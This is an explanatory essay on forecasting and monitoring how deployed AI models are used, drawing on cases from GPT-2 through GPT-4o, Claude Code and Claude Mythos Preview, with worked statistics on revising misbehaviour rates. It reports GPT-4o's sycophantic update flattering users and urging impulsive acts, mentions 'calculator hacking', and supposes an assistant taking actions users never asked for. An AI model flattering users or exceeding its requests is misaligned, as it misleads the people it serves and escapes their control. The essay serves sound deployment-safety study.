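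In November, however, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. If this is accurate, OpenAI had overestimated how many people would misuse the model.

But OpenAI could see little of how people used GPT-2. Anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model in private, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Searching the web for GPT-2's writing would not have helped much either. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be usable. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones, so 84% of its flags would be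 false. At 99.9% accuracy, 9% would be false.

No one can tell what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything about GPT-2 in February. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or perhaps few people wanted to misuse a model that usually needed several attempts to produce a good sample. It did not stop capable groups from replicating GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had done so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an independent researcher who announced that he had replicated the model and would publish it.

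OpenAI's list of useful applications also left out completing programmers' code. DeepTabNine used GPT-2 for this in July 2019, and code completion later became one of the main uses of language models at work.

### The misuse OpenAI found in its API

OpenAI could see much more of how people used its next model, GPT-3, because customers' requests ran on OpenAI's own servers. It offered the model through its API from June 2020, at first to a small group in a private beta. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares the misuse the company had prepared for with the misuse it encountered.

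OpenAI worried most about influence operations, in which governments or political groups spread misleading content under false identities. It also expected people to write malware with Codex, its coding model. It wrote its rules and built its detection systems around these risks. Over the next two years, it caught and stopped hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Role-play in AI Dungeon had already strayed far from the customer's stated purpose.

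OpenAI failed to predict the mix of misuses. It says that it had not anticipated some of these uses, and had anticipated others but not how common they would be. For instance, spam was on its 2019 list of fears about GPT-2, but OpenAI had not estimated what share of misuse each item would account for, so the list gave it no reason to prepare for spam before propaganda.

OpenAI chose the wrong precaution for GPT-3 because it had mispredicted the mix of misuses. People who ran earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of the model's output. It later let a small number of customers generate longer text and found that the caps had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content could be the greater danger. The pilot let OpenAI test its assumption on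 a small scale, although customers who know that a developer is watching may be more careful than others.

The errors also delayed OpenAI's response to some kinds of misuse, because it had no clear policy on them. Existing academic tests were of limited help, since many used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those people really send, and some left out categories, such as erotic content, that OpenAI had found to accompany misuse.

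The account does not show that influence operations were rare, because OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and a competent propagandist tries harder to avoid detection than someone selling fake medicine. OpenAI also published no totals for each kind of misuse, so outsiders cannot calculate how wrong its expectations were.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The failure OpenAI has documented most fully concerns a behaviour rate. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and did not announce the change because it expected it to be subtle. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before launch, including an A/B test, which compares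 the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who keep the old one.

| Evidence | Result before launch |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers who spent time talking to the model | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Launch tests for sycophancy | None existed |

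OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and other teams were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work was part of the launch process yet. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. The expert testers did not mention sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI chose to launch because its automated tests and A/B results were good, even though its testers felt a vague unease. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the company's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of those results. OpenAI itself called the launch the wrong decision.

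The A/B test failed because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also been used to train the update. OpenAI believes this new training signal helped to weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people like at first sight, and the test then partly measured whether users liked them. Testing ten times as many users would have reduced the margin of error, but the result would have been just as misleading.

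It is harder to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved, because OpenAI has not published how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose 2 of 20 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about both of them and about 8 of the 18 good ones. An update that makes testers uneasy then has a 20% chance of being bad, which is twice the usual risk, but the unease is still probably a false alarm. Even so, a 20% chance could justify a week's delay to find out what is bothering the testers, because a delay does much less harm than a bad launch.

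OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that developers usually don't have time to retrain a deployed system when they need to correct it. OpenAI didn't need to retrain because it still had the old model.

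OpenAI says that people had also begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier and which had not been a main focus of its safety work. This change made the model's flattery more harmful, since flattery does more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone making a minor decision. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

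OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative. Tests for sycophancy won't catch other problems that nobody is measuring. Deployment simulation therefore includes an automated search for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't already listed, and this search found calculator hacking.

### Claude Code and Cowork

Unplanned uses are often harmless, and they can show a developer what to build next. Anthropic made Claude Code for programmers, who typed instructions to it in a terminal, a text window for entering commands. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) reports that programmers used it for coding, as expected, "and then quickly began using it for almost everything else". VentureBeat quotes Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, as saying that people were using it to research holidays and build slide decks.

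Anthropic could have learned this without looking at any customer's records. It says its own marketing and data teams had started using Claude Code instead of the ordinary chat product because Claude Code could handle long, multi-step tasks. These teams were lead users in von Hippel's sense.

The capability was also publicly known. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, wrote that he had long considered Claude Code a general agent "disguised as a developer tool", since it could help with any task that a computer can do by running code or commands. The forecast of the mix of uses failed because Anthropic, at least in its public account, started from the intended customer. A forecast based on what the tool could do would have included many more uses, though it would not have shown which of them people would take up.

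Anthropic changed its products in response. It renamed its software kit for building on Claude Code to the Claude Agent SDK. Anthropic's *Migrate to Claude Agent SDK* gives uses beyond coding as the reason. On 12 January 2026 it released Cowork, which offers much the same abilities to people who do not write code. Users choose a folder in which Claude can read, edit and create files.

Anthropic released Cowork in stages and said it was releasing the product early to learn what people would use it for. The first users needed a Mac and a subscription to one of Anthropic's Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic added subscribers on the $20 plan after four days, team and enterprise customers a week later, and Windows users on 10 February.

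Four days is long enough to find crashes and obvious faults, but too short to learn how habits form. People who already pay at least $100 a month for Claude are also unlikely to use it as a newcomer would, and they probably know more about its mistakes. Anthropic warns that Claude can delete files if told to, and that it may misread an instruction. Even if such errors happened equally often to programmers and office workers, a programmer who keeps backups may lose ten minutes to one, while an office worker may lose the only copy of a report.

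Anthropic has not said what share of Claude Code's use was for work other than coding when it decided to build Cowork. The phrase "almost everything else" describes how varied those other uses were, and it would fit whether they made up 5% of sessions or 50%.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, which eventually grew to about 50 organisations, and withheld it from everyone else. Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare.

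The forecast of capability was accurate. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and several were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical, and people, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them. Of those, about 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

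In those checks of real software, 62% of the flaws were serious, a rate that a benchmark could not have provided. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 flaws and projected nearly 3,900 serious ones. The projection assumes that the checked flaws resemble the rest. If the reviewers started with the most convincing reports, it is too high.

The clearest consequence seen during restricted access was that finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and they had patched 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic had not published a forecast of how many patches to expect, so there is no prediction to compare with this result. But anyone who had counted the discovered flaws as a gain in security would have been far too optimistic about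 the first weeks, because an unpatched flaw still leaves users exposed.

The share of flaws that maintainers eventually fix could be higher than 14%, because many of the reports were recent, the normal deadline before disclosure is 90 days, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches that maintainers made without an announcement. The share also depends on who fixes the flaws. Businesses that used an Anthropic product with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

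Project Glasswing's first partners included few organisations from industries such as power, water and healthcare, which also needed protection. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, including some from these industries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A hospital with old equipment may take much longer than a software company to install a patch, and the first stage could give little evidence about such delays.

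The release to partners also could not show how many people would misuse the model. Anthropic had chosen the partners because they defend important software, so a low rate of attacks among them would not predict the rate among other users. The partners could not test the safeguards for a public release either, because those safeguards did not exist. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had.

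The following week, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 to all users and Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners, as The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. On 12 June it received the US directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both for every customer to comply. Usage fell to zero because of a government decision, and a forecaster could not have estimated the likelihood of that decision from records of how partners had used Mythos Preview.

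A restricted release also works only for a limited time, because the developer can't stop others from building similar models. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. Other groups had similarly replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still releasing it in stages.

### How early evidence misleads

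Developers rarely choose early users at random. They may pick people they trust, people who pay the most, or people who volunteer, and each choice changes the mix of uses. Anthropic (2026) found that people adopted Claude unevenly even after its general release, with use concentrated in rich countries and in a small set of specialised tasks.

A developer can partly correct for differences between trial users and later users. Suppose a file-handling agent deletes the wrong file in 1 of every 100,000 sessions with programmers and in 20 of every 100,000 with other people, who give vaguer instructions. If programmers account for 80% of sessions in the trial, the overall rate is 4.8 per 100,000. If they account for 10% after general release, it rises to 18.1. A developer that recorded the error rate for each group during the trial could have calculated the second figure in advance if it had a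 good guess at the later mix of users. It could not have done so if the trial had included only programmers.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests letting a neutral third party, such as a "staged release board", choose who gets early access. It argues that this would reveal a wider range of uses, though still not all of them. Having a third party choose would also address a conflict of interest, since outside testers may keep quiet about unflattering results if they think the developer will cut off their access.

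Small trials miss rare events, and more conversations per person may not help. If a chatbot reinforced delusions in one user in 20,000, someone already vulnerable, a trial with 1,000 users would have only about a 5% chance of including such a person, however many messages they sent. The developer would need about 60,000 users for a 95% chance. Among 500 million users, the same rate would affect 25,000 people.

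Short trials miss slow effects, no matter how many people take part. If people take three months to become dependent on a chatbot's approval, a two-week trial with a million users will find no cases. OpenAI gave a version of this explanation for the GPT-4o update. In a statement that the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

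A longer and wider trial would reduce these problems, but it would also expose more people to a system that may be harmful and delay everyone else's access to a useful one. A developer may reasonably accept a brief trial for a coding assistant, because mistakes are usually easy to reverse. The case for waiting is stronger for a model that can find flaws in hospital software, at least until rivals release something similar.

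### How common surprises are

The GPT-4o update alone is enough to establish that a model can pass offline tests and an A/B test and still behave badly within days of release. But such cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens, however many are collected, because developers seldom write up the forecasts that came true.

In a hypothetical set of 100 launches, 10 bring a serious surprise. Developers publish accounts of 8 of those 10, because users have noticed and want an explanation, but of only 2 of the 90 that went as planned. Surprises therefore appear in 80% of the published accounts, eight times the true rate. Published accounts can also understate the rate of surprises when a developer hides an embarrassing failure or never detects it.

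OpenAI said in its post-mortem that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the withdrawn update was one of the five and the other four went well, the observed failure rate is 20%, but with so few updates the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 72%.

Most of these accounts also describe the original forecast only after the outcome was known. OpenAI's 2019 list of GPT-2's possible uses is an exception. Its cap on GPT-3's output is nearly as good as evidence of a forecast, because the company would not have built the cap unless it expected people to generate long propaganda articles. For Claude Code, the only evidence is Anthropic's later statement that it had expected developers to use the tool to write code. People who know how something turned out tend to remember their expectations as closer to the result than they were, or to tell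 a neater story about the surprise. Developers could provide better evidence by registering a forecast before every launch and publishing all the results, including the unsurprising ones.

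## Revising a forecast as use patterns emerge

A developer that registers a forecast before launch can revise it once real use begins. It should decide in advance how it will make revisions, because people who have already seen the results can usually interpret them to support what they already wanted to do.

### The procedure

A full revision has six steps:

1. Record the forecast with its assumptions, its uncertainty and an expiry date.
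2. Choose what to watch.
3. Set thresholds, and write down what will happen if the results cross them.
4. Update the estimate as evidence arrives.
5. Score the original forecast.
6. Decide whether safeguards or access must change.

An expiry date stops people from relying on a forecast long after the system has changed. It works best alongside conditions that end the forecast early. Suppose an AI assistant that can edit a user's documents sometimes takes actions the user did not ask for. The developer could forecast 2 such cases per 100,000 conversations and let the forecast lapse after three months, or sooner if the assistant gains a new tool.

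The developer should watch whatever could change its decision, including the use mix, the behaviour rate, and signs that appear before a harm is confirmed, such as users reversing what the assistant did. It also needs to check enough conversations to notice a change. If it checks 100,000 conversations and raises an alarm at nine cases, it will miss a third of increases from 5 to 10 per 100,000, and it will raise a false alarm 7% of the time when the rate is still 5. If it checks 400,000 and raises an alarm at 28 cases, it will catch about 98% of such increases and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when the rate hasn't changed.

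Thresholds need an exact definition of failure. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the US will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants because its false positive rates differed by race. The tool's developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Both sides used the same data but defined failure differently, so more data would not have settled the dispute.

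A threshold can also account for uncertainty. The developer of the document assistant might decide to restrict it whenever there is more than a 20% chance that the true rate exceeds 10 per 100,000. A more harmful behaviour would justify acting on a smaller chance.

The developer should score the original version of its forecast. A forecast revised every week will look accurate in the end, even if the first version, which the developer used to make its launch decision, was badly wrong.

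### A worked update

To update a rate, the developer first has to say how much evidence its forecast is worth. One convenient way is to describe the uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a curve over possible rates that has two settings, a shape *a* and a weight *b*. A forecast with shape 2 and weight 100,000 counts as much as having already seen 2 cases in 100,000 conversations. If the developer then finds *K* cases in *N* new conversations, the new estimate is

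$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{a+K}{b+N}$$

Suppose the developer checks 200,000 conversations after launch and finds 14 cases. The estimate becomes (2 + 14)/(100,000 + 200,000), or 5.3 per 100,000. The rate in the new conversations alone was 7 per 100,000, so the forecast pulls the estimate down a little. The 95% range also narrows slightly, from 0.2–5.6 per 100,000 before launch to 3.0–8.2 now.

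Overconfidence in a forecast is dangerous because it slows every later correction. If the developer had been ten times as sure of its forecast, with a shape of 20 and a weight of 1 million, the same 14 cases would have moved the estimate only to 2.8. A developer can choose a sensible weight by looking at how far off its earlier forecasts were.

The formula averages the forecast and the new data even when they conflict, so the developer should also check how surprising the data are. Under the original forecast, the probability of finding 14 or more cases was only about 2%. The result could be due to chance, but it is a reason to read the 14 conversations before trusting the average.

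The developer then gives the assistant a tool for sending email. In the next 50,000 conversations, 12 contain an action the user did not ask for, a rate of 24 per 100,000. Pooling these with the earlier conversations gives 28 cases in 350,000, or 8.0 per 100,000. But most of those conversations came before the tool was added, so the pooled rate mostly describes a system that people no longer use.

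A compromise is to keep the old evidence but reduce its weight. If *w* is the fraction of its weight that the developer keeps, then

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{wa+K}{wb+N}$$

Before the tool was added, there were 16 cases (*a*) in 300,000 conversations (*b*). With *w* at one fifth, this old evidence counts as 3.2 cases in 60,000 conversations. Adding the new evidence, 12 cases in 50,000 conversations, gives 15.2 cases in 110,000, or 13.8 per 100,000.

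| Weight kept on old evidence | Estimate per 100,000 | Chance that the true rate is above 10 | Chance, before the new data, of 12 or more cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.0 | 10% | 0.015% |
| Half | 10.0 | 47% | 0.05% |
| One fifth | 13.8 | 87% | 0.3% |
| None | 24.0 | Over 99% | No forecast |

The developer would leave the assistant unchanged if it gave the old evidence full weight, but would restrict it if it gave that evidence half weight or less. At full weight, the chance is 10%, which is below the developer's 20% threshold. A developer that picked the weight after seeing this table could justify either decision, so the weight belongs in the plan it writes before launch.

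### Choosing the discount

The best guide to how much weight old evidence should get is what happened after similar changes. A developer that has added six tools in the past can go back to each launch, try several weights, and see which would have best predicted the next month's cases. If rates barely moved after most of the launches, it should keep most of the old evidence. Most developers won't have a long record of comparable changes, so they should calculate the result for a range of weights, as in the table, and check whether the weight changes their decision.

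The developer can often avoid applying a single discount to all the old evidence by separating conversations that used a new tool from those that didn't. Suppose that people used the email tool in 15,000 of the 50,000 new conversations, and that 10 of the 12 cases occurred there. The other 35,000 conversations contained 2 cases, which is close to the old rate. For conversations without the tool, the developer can therefore give the old evidence full weight and estimate the rate from 18 cases in 335,000 conversations, or 5.4 per 100,000. For conversations with the tool, it ignores the old evidence and estimates 67 per 100,000. The developer now also knows that it should restrict the email tool but not document editing.

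The new data can also help the developer choose how much weight to give the old evidence. The last column of the table shows that 12 cases would have been very surprising even with the old evidence cut to a fifth. A weight of 2% or 3% would have made that count most likely, which favours discarding nearly all the old evidence. But a single count is a weak basis for choosing a weight, and using the same count again to update the estimate overstates the developer's certainty.

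Some changes call for discarding the old forecast. If a tool makes a behaviour possible for the first time, the old rate of zero carries no information about the new one. Forecasters should also discard the old forecast if the developer changes the definition of a case, or replaces the grader without checking that the old and new graders agree. They should do the same if the forecast's stated conditions have failed and nobody can say which parts of the old evidence still apply.

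The weight given to the old evidence matters less as new data accumulate. If the rate stays at 24 per 100,000 for 500,000 conversations, the estimate is 17 with full weight on the old evidence, 22 with one-fifth weight and 24 with none. All three are above the threshold of 10. The weight matters most in the first weeks after a change, when the developer has little data and may have the most to gain from acting quickly.

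### False alarms from repeated looks

The more often a developer checks its monitoring data, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If it tests each week's cases separately, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm over a year in which nothing changes. If it tracks twenty behaviours, it should expect about one false alarm a week, and its staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

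Adding each week's data to a running total reduces false alarms from repeated checks but doesn't eliminate them. If a test has a 5% false alarm rate when run once, running it at twenty evenly spaced points as the total grows gives about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer can just as easily make the opposite error. If it keeps checking until the rate falls below its limit and then declares the problem solved, the rate will eventually fall that low by chance.

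The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence at each check. If the developer makes 52 weekly checks and allows each a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance of any false alarm in the year is about 5%. With this stricter standard, the developer will take longer to detect real changes.

Statisticians have also developed "anytime-valid" methods, which remain reliable however often someone looks. Vadlamani and colleagues recommend building audits of deployed AI on methods of this general kind. One version keeps a running score that compares two explanations of the data, that the rate is still *r*<sub>0</sub> and that it has risen to *r*<sub>1</sub>:

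$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{r_1}{r_0}\right)^{K} e^{-(r_1-r_0)N}$$

Each case raises the score, and each conversation without one lowers it slightly. If the rate is still *r*<sub>0</sub>, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the developer checks it after every conversation.

In the example, *r*<sub>0</sub> is 5.3 per 100,000, and the developer wants to know whether the rate has doubled. After 12 cases in 50,000 conversations, the score is about 285, far above 20. The old rate is uncertain, but using the top of its range, 8.2, still gives a score of 66. The guarantee assumes that cases occur independently. If one user posts a trick that makes the assistant misbehave, dozens of cases may follow in a day. The alarm would then correctly indicate that something had happened, but it would not show that ordinary users faced twice the risk.

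### Telling a changed use mix from a changed system

Once an alarm turns out to be real, the developer has to find out whether people are asking for different things or the system is responding differently. If an update made the system worse, the developer can restore the previous version, but that won't help if the system is the same and its users have moved on to riskier tasks.

The most direct way to separate the effect of changed requests from the effect of a changed system is to hold one fixed and measure again. Williams and colleagues replayed two sets of conversations with the same model to measure how much of their forecast error came from the conversations. A developer can extend this method by replaying requests from before and after the change with both the old system and the new one.

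| | Requests from before the email tool | Requests from after the email tool |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 5 | 6 |
| New system | 8 | 24 |

The rate rose by 19. Changing only the requests adds 1, because the old system cannot send email however often people ask. Changing only the system adds 3, because few of the old requests involved email. The remaining 15 appear only when the system can send email and people ask it to. A developer that ran only one of these comparisons would have concluded that the problem was minor.

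To fill in such a table, the developer needs the old system, including its instructions and tools, so it should keep them when it launches an update. It also needs a realistic imitation of the email service, because replaying the requests through the real service could send thousands of messages.

A fixed test set takes fewer resources and can run every day. The developer gives the live system the same prompts each time, with the same settings and grader. If the test results stay steady while the rate in real conversations climbs, people are probably asking for different things. If the test results change too, something in the system has changed. The set should contain many prompts likely to cause failures, because at a rate of 5 per 100,000, 20,000 ordinary prompts would produce only about one case. The failure rate on the set will therefore be much higher than in real use, so the developer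 should use it only to detect changes.

Test sets also become less informative over time. They can't include uses that people invent later, and a model may do better on a test because its developer trained it on similar prompts. The developer should therefore add a fresh sample of real requests every few months and keep running the old set alongside it.

Neither method is much use without a dated log of every change to the model, its instructions, its tools and the graders. If a rate jumps and the log shows that a new system prompt went live the same day, the developer can test whether the prompt caused the jump by restoring the old one for some users. Releasing changes one at a time also helps, because if a new prompt and a new tool arrive on the same day, the developer can't tell from the log which one caused a jump.

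### How data from after release can mislead

The developer also has to ask where its numbers came from. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in automated driving, where public data go back further than they do for chatbots.

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. People have used these reports to rank companies, although the state did not design them for that. A company that tests on quiet roads can report fewer disengagements than one that tests in a busy city, even if its cars are worse. The reports also left out some testing, such as on private roads. California has since changed what companies must report, so figures from different years may not be comparable.

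A federal scheme collects crash reports, but some are duplicates or contain unverified details. The counts also aren't adjusted for distance driven. If one company's cars have twice as many crashes as another's but drive ten times as far, they are safer per mile. Raw counts can be just as misleading for AI. If complaints about an assistant rise from 30 to 60 a month while conversations triple, the complaint rate has fallen by a third. If the developer also moved the complaint button to a more obvious place, the rate of problems may have fallen further, because a larger share of the people who have problems now report them.

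Companies usually have the best data on how much their systems are used, which is needed to calculate how frequently an event occurs. Researchers with access to Waymo's mileage, for example, could compare its cars' crash rate over 7.14 million miles with that of human drivers. Lin and colleagues do not think company involvement invalidates such a study, but they want its methods to be open and independent researchers to repeat it where possible. They propose writing an "evaluation contract" that states what is being measured, among which users, how often the event could have happened, and what the comparison is.

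If a forecast has changed the data, counting more carefully cannot fix them. This effect resembles performative prediction, and a hospital simulation shows how it can degrade later models. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes the simulation, which was run by researchers at Michigan and the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. They used 130,000 critical care admissions at two large hospital groups, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, to simulate what happens when doctors act on a model's predictions.

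A model's success can distort the data used to train the next one. Suppose that 100 patients have a pattern of test results that leads to 30 deaths without extra treatment. A model flags them, doctors give them the extra treatment early, and only 10 die. The hospital's records now link that pattern to 10 deaths, and a new model trained on those records will rate such patients as much less ill than they are. If doctors trust it and stop the extra treatment, deaths could return to 30.

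The researchers simulated three situations:

- A hospital retrains its model on data from after the model came into use. Retraining is the standard remedy when a model's accuracy declines, and it can help at first, but the simulation showed that it can also make the model worse.
- A hospital builds a second model after the first is in use. Doctors who prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because of one model's warnings also prevent some deaths, so the records mislead a later model that predicts death.
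- A hospital runs two models at the same time. Once doctors act on one model's predictions, the other's are out of date unless someone collects new measurements from the patients.

A simulation can show that this could happen, but the harm to real hospitals depends on how often doctors follow the predictions and how well the treatment works. Akhil Vaid, the study's first author, recommends that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected. He and his colleagues could then treat those records differently in later training. Vaid also says the findings apply to predictive models outside medicine.

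Adding a safeguard can distort the usage data that an AI developer relies on for forecasts. If a filter blocks most requests to write scam emails, the logs will contain few scam emails. Someone who forecasts the next model's behaviour from those logs may conclude that hardly anyone wants to write them, and remove the filter. The developer can avoid this mistake by marking every conversation in which the filter intervened and counting those separately. It can also privately rerun the blocked requests without the filter to measure what the system would have done.

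### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers the most advanced models and contains most of the revision procedure. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models that describes how people have used it and how the company expects them to use it. The report must explain the assumptions behind that expectation and list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for the model's safety would no longer hold. This is close to a forecast that states the conditions that would end it early.

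After release, the company must monitor the model's capabilities, behaviour and effects. The code's suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for people who find faults, and searches of public forums for patterns of use. The company must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as at least as safe as one that has already passed assessment.

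The company must update its report if it has reason to think that its safety case has been seriously weakened. The code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions that the company listed has come true.
- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, for instance because of further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
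- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence or better tests suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

If the company itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it. It must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip that update if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The first exemption has no condition about use, so a company whose users had moved from coding to medical advice could skip the routine update. It would still have to update the report if the change in use weakened its safety case.

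Serious incidents have shorter deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

The code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that has never scored its forecasts would struggle to show how accurate they were. The code sets no numbers, so each company decides what counts as a material change and how large its margin should be, and the AI Office judges whether those choices were reasonable. CSET said the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying duties on 2 August 2026, and developers of models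 released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Developers also write their own re-testing rules. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, called for a full reassessment once a model had improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for a new review when a major change in how the company offered a model, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights, made its earlier reports out of date. Companies revise these policies often, so a forecaster should check which version was in force when a model came out. Rules based on compute or elapsed time are easy to check, but they can fail to trigger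 a re-test when people suddenly start using a system for different purposes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for some changes in advance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks for a plan in three parts. The manufacturer describes each change it intends to make, sets out how it will test the change and what results would be good enough, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA asks for the same three parts in its August 2025 edition.

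For example, a company that sells software for reading scans could plan to retrain it on new scans, and promise to release the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as the old one in a fresh test set. The company needs a new application for most significant changes that the plan does not mention. The FDA's guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is, and a company that departs from an authorised plan can have its product seized.

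Under these plans, the manufacturer writes down the thresholds before anyone sees the results, and a regulator agrees to them. The plans would be hard to apply to a general chatbot. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep the same intended use. A chatbot has no single intended use, and many of the changes that matter come from its users or from companies that build on it. An approach like the FDA's would work better for one narrow part of a system, such as an email tool whose developer commits, before each update, to a maximum rate of unwanted messages.

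### Monitoring or prediction

Because forecasts of use often go wrong, a developer might prefer to focus on monitoring. Monitoring can detect uses that nobody imagined, and it measures the system people actually use. It is also normal in other fields. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that the FDA keeps tracking the effects of drugs across the population after they reach the market. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also correct mistakes quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o within days.

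The main objection is that monitoring detects a harm only after it has happened. If the assistant with the email tool handles 100 million conversations a month, a rate of 24 cases per 100,000 conversations means about 800 cases a day. If the developer takes ten days to notice and fix the problem, there will have been about 8,000 cases. That may be acceptable if a typical case is a clumsy message to a colleague, but not if it is the publication of someone's medical records, because nobody can make them private again.

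The first case of a very serious harm may already be a disaster, so it helps to watch for near misses. If about one unwanted email in a thousand reveals something seriously damaging, the developer can learn about that risk from the other 999. This works only while the ratio stays stable, and some harms have no visible near misses. For example, an attacker who uses a model to plan a crime in private may leave nothing in the logs that looks like one.

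Monitoring also depends on prediction, because someone has to decide which behaviours to track, how many conversations to read, and how fast the company must be able to respond. The EU code calls for both monitoring and prediction. It cites the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and says companies should extrapolate current rates of adoption when identifying risks.

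A developer can limit how many people use a new feature until it has enough evidence to narrow its forecast. Suppose it needs ten days to react to a problem and can accept at most 10 seriously harmful emails in that time. If its forecast allows for as many as 22 such emails per 100,000 conversations, it should start with no more than about 45,000 conversations over those ten days and widen access as the forecast range narrows. If even one harmful email would be too many, no starting size is small enough, and the developer has to rely on what it can learn before release.
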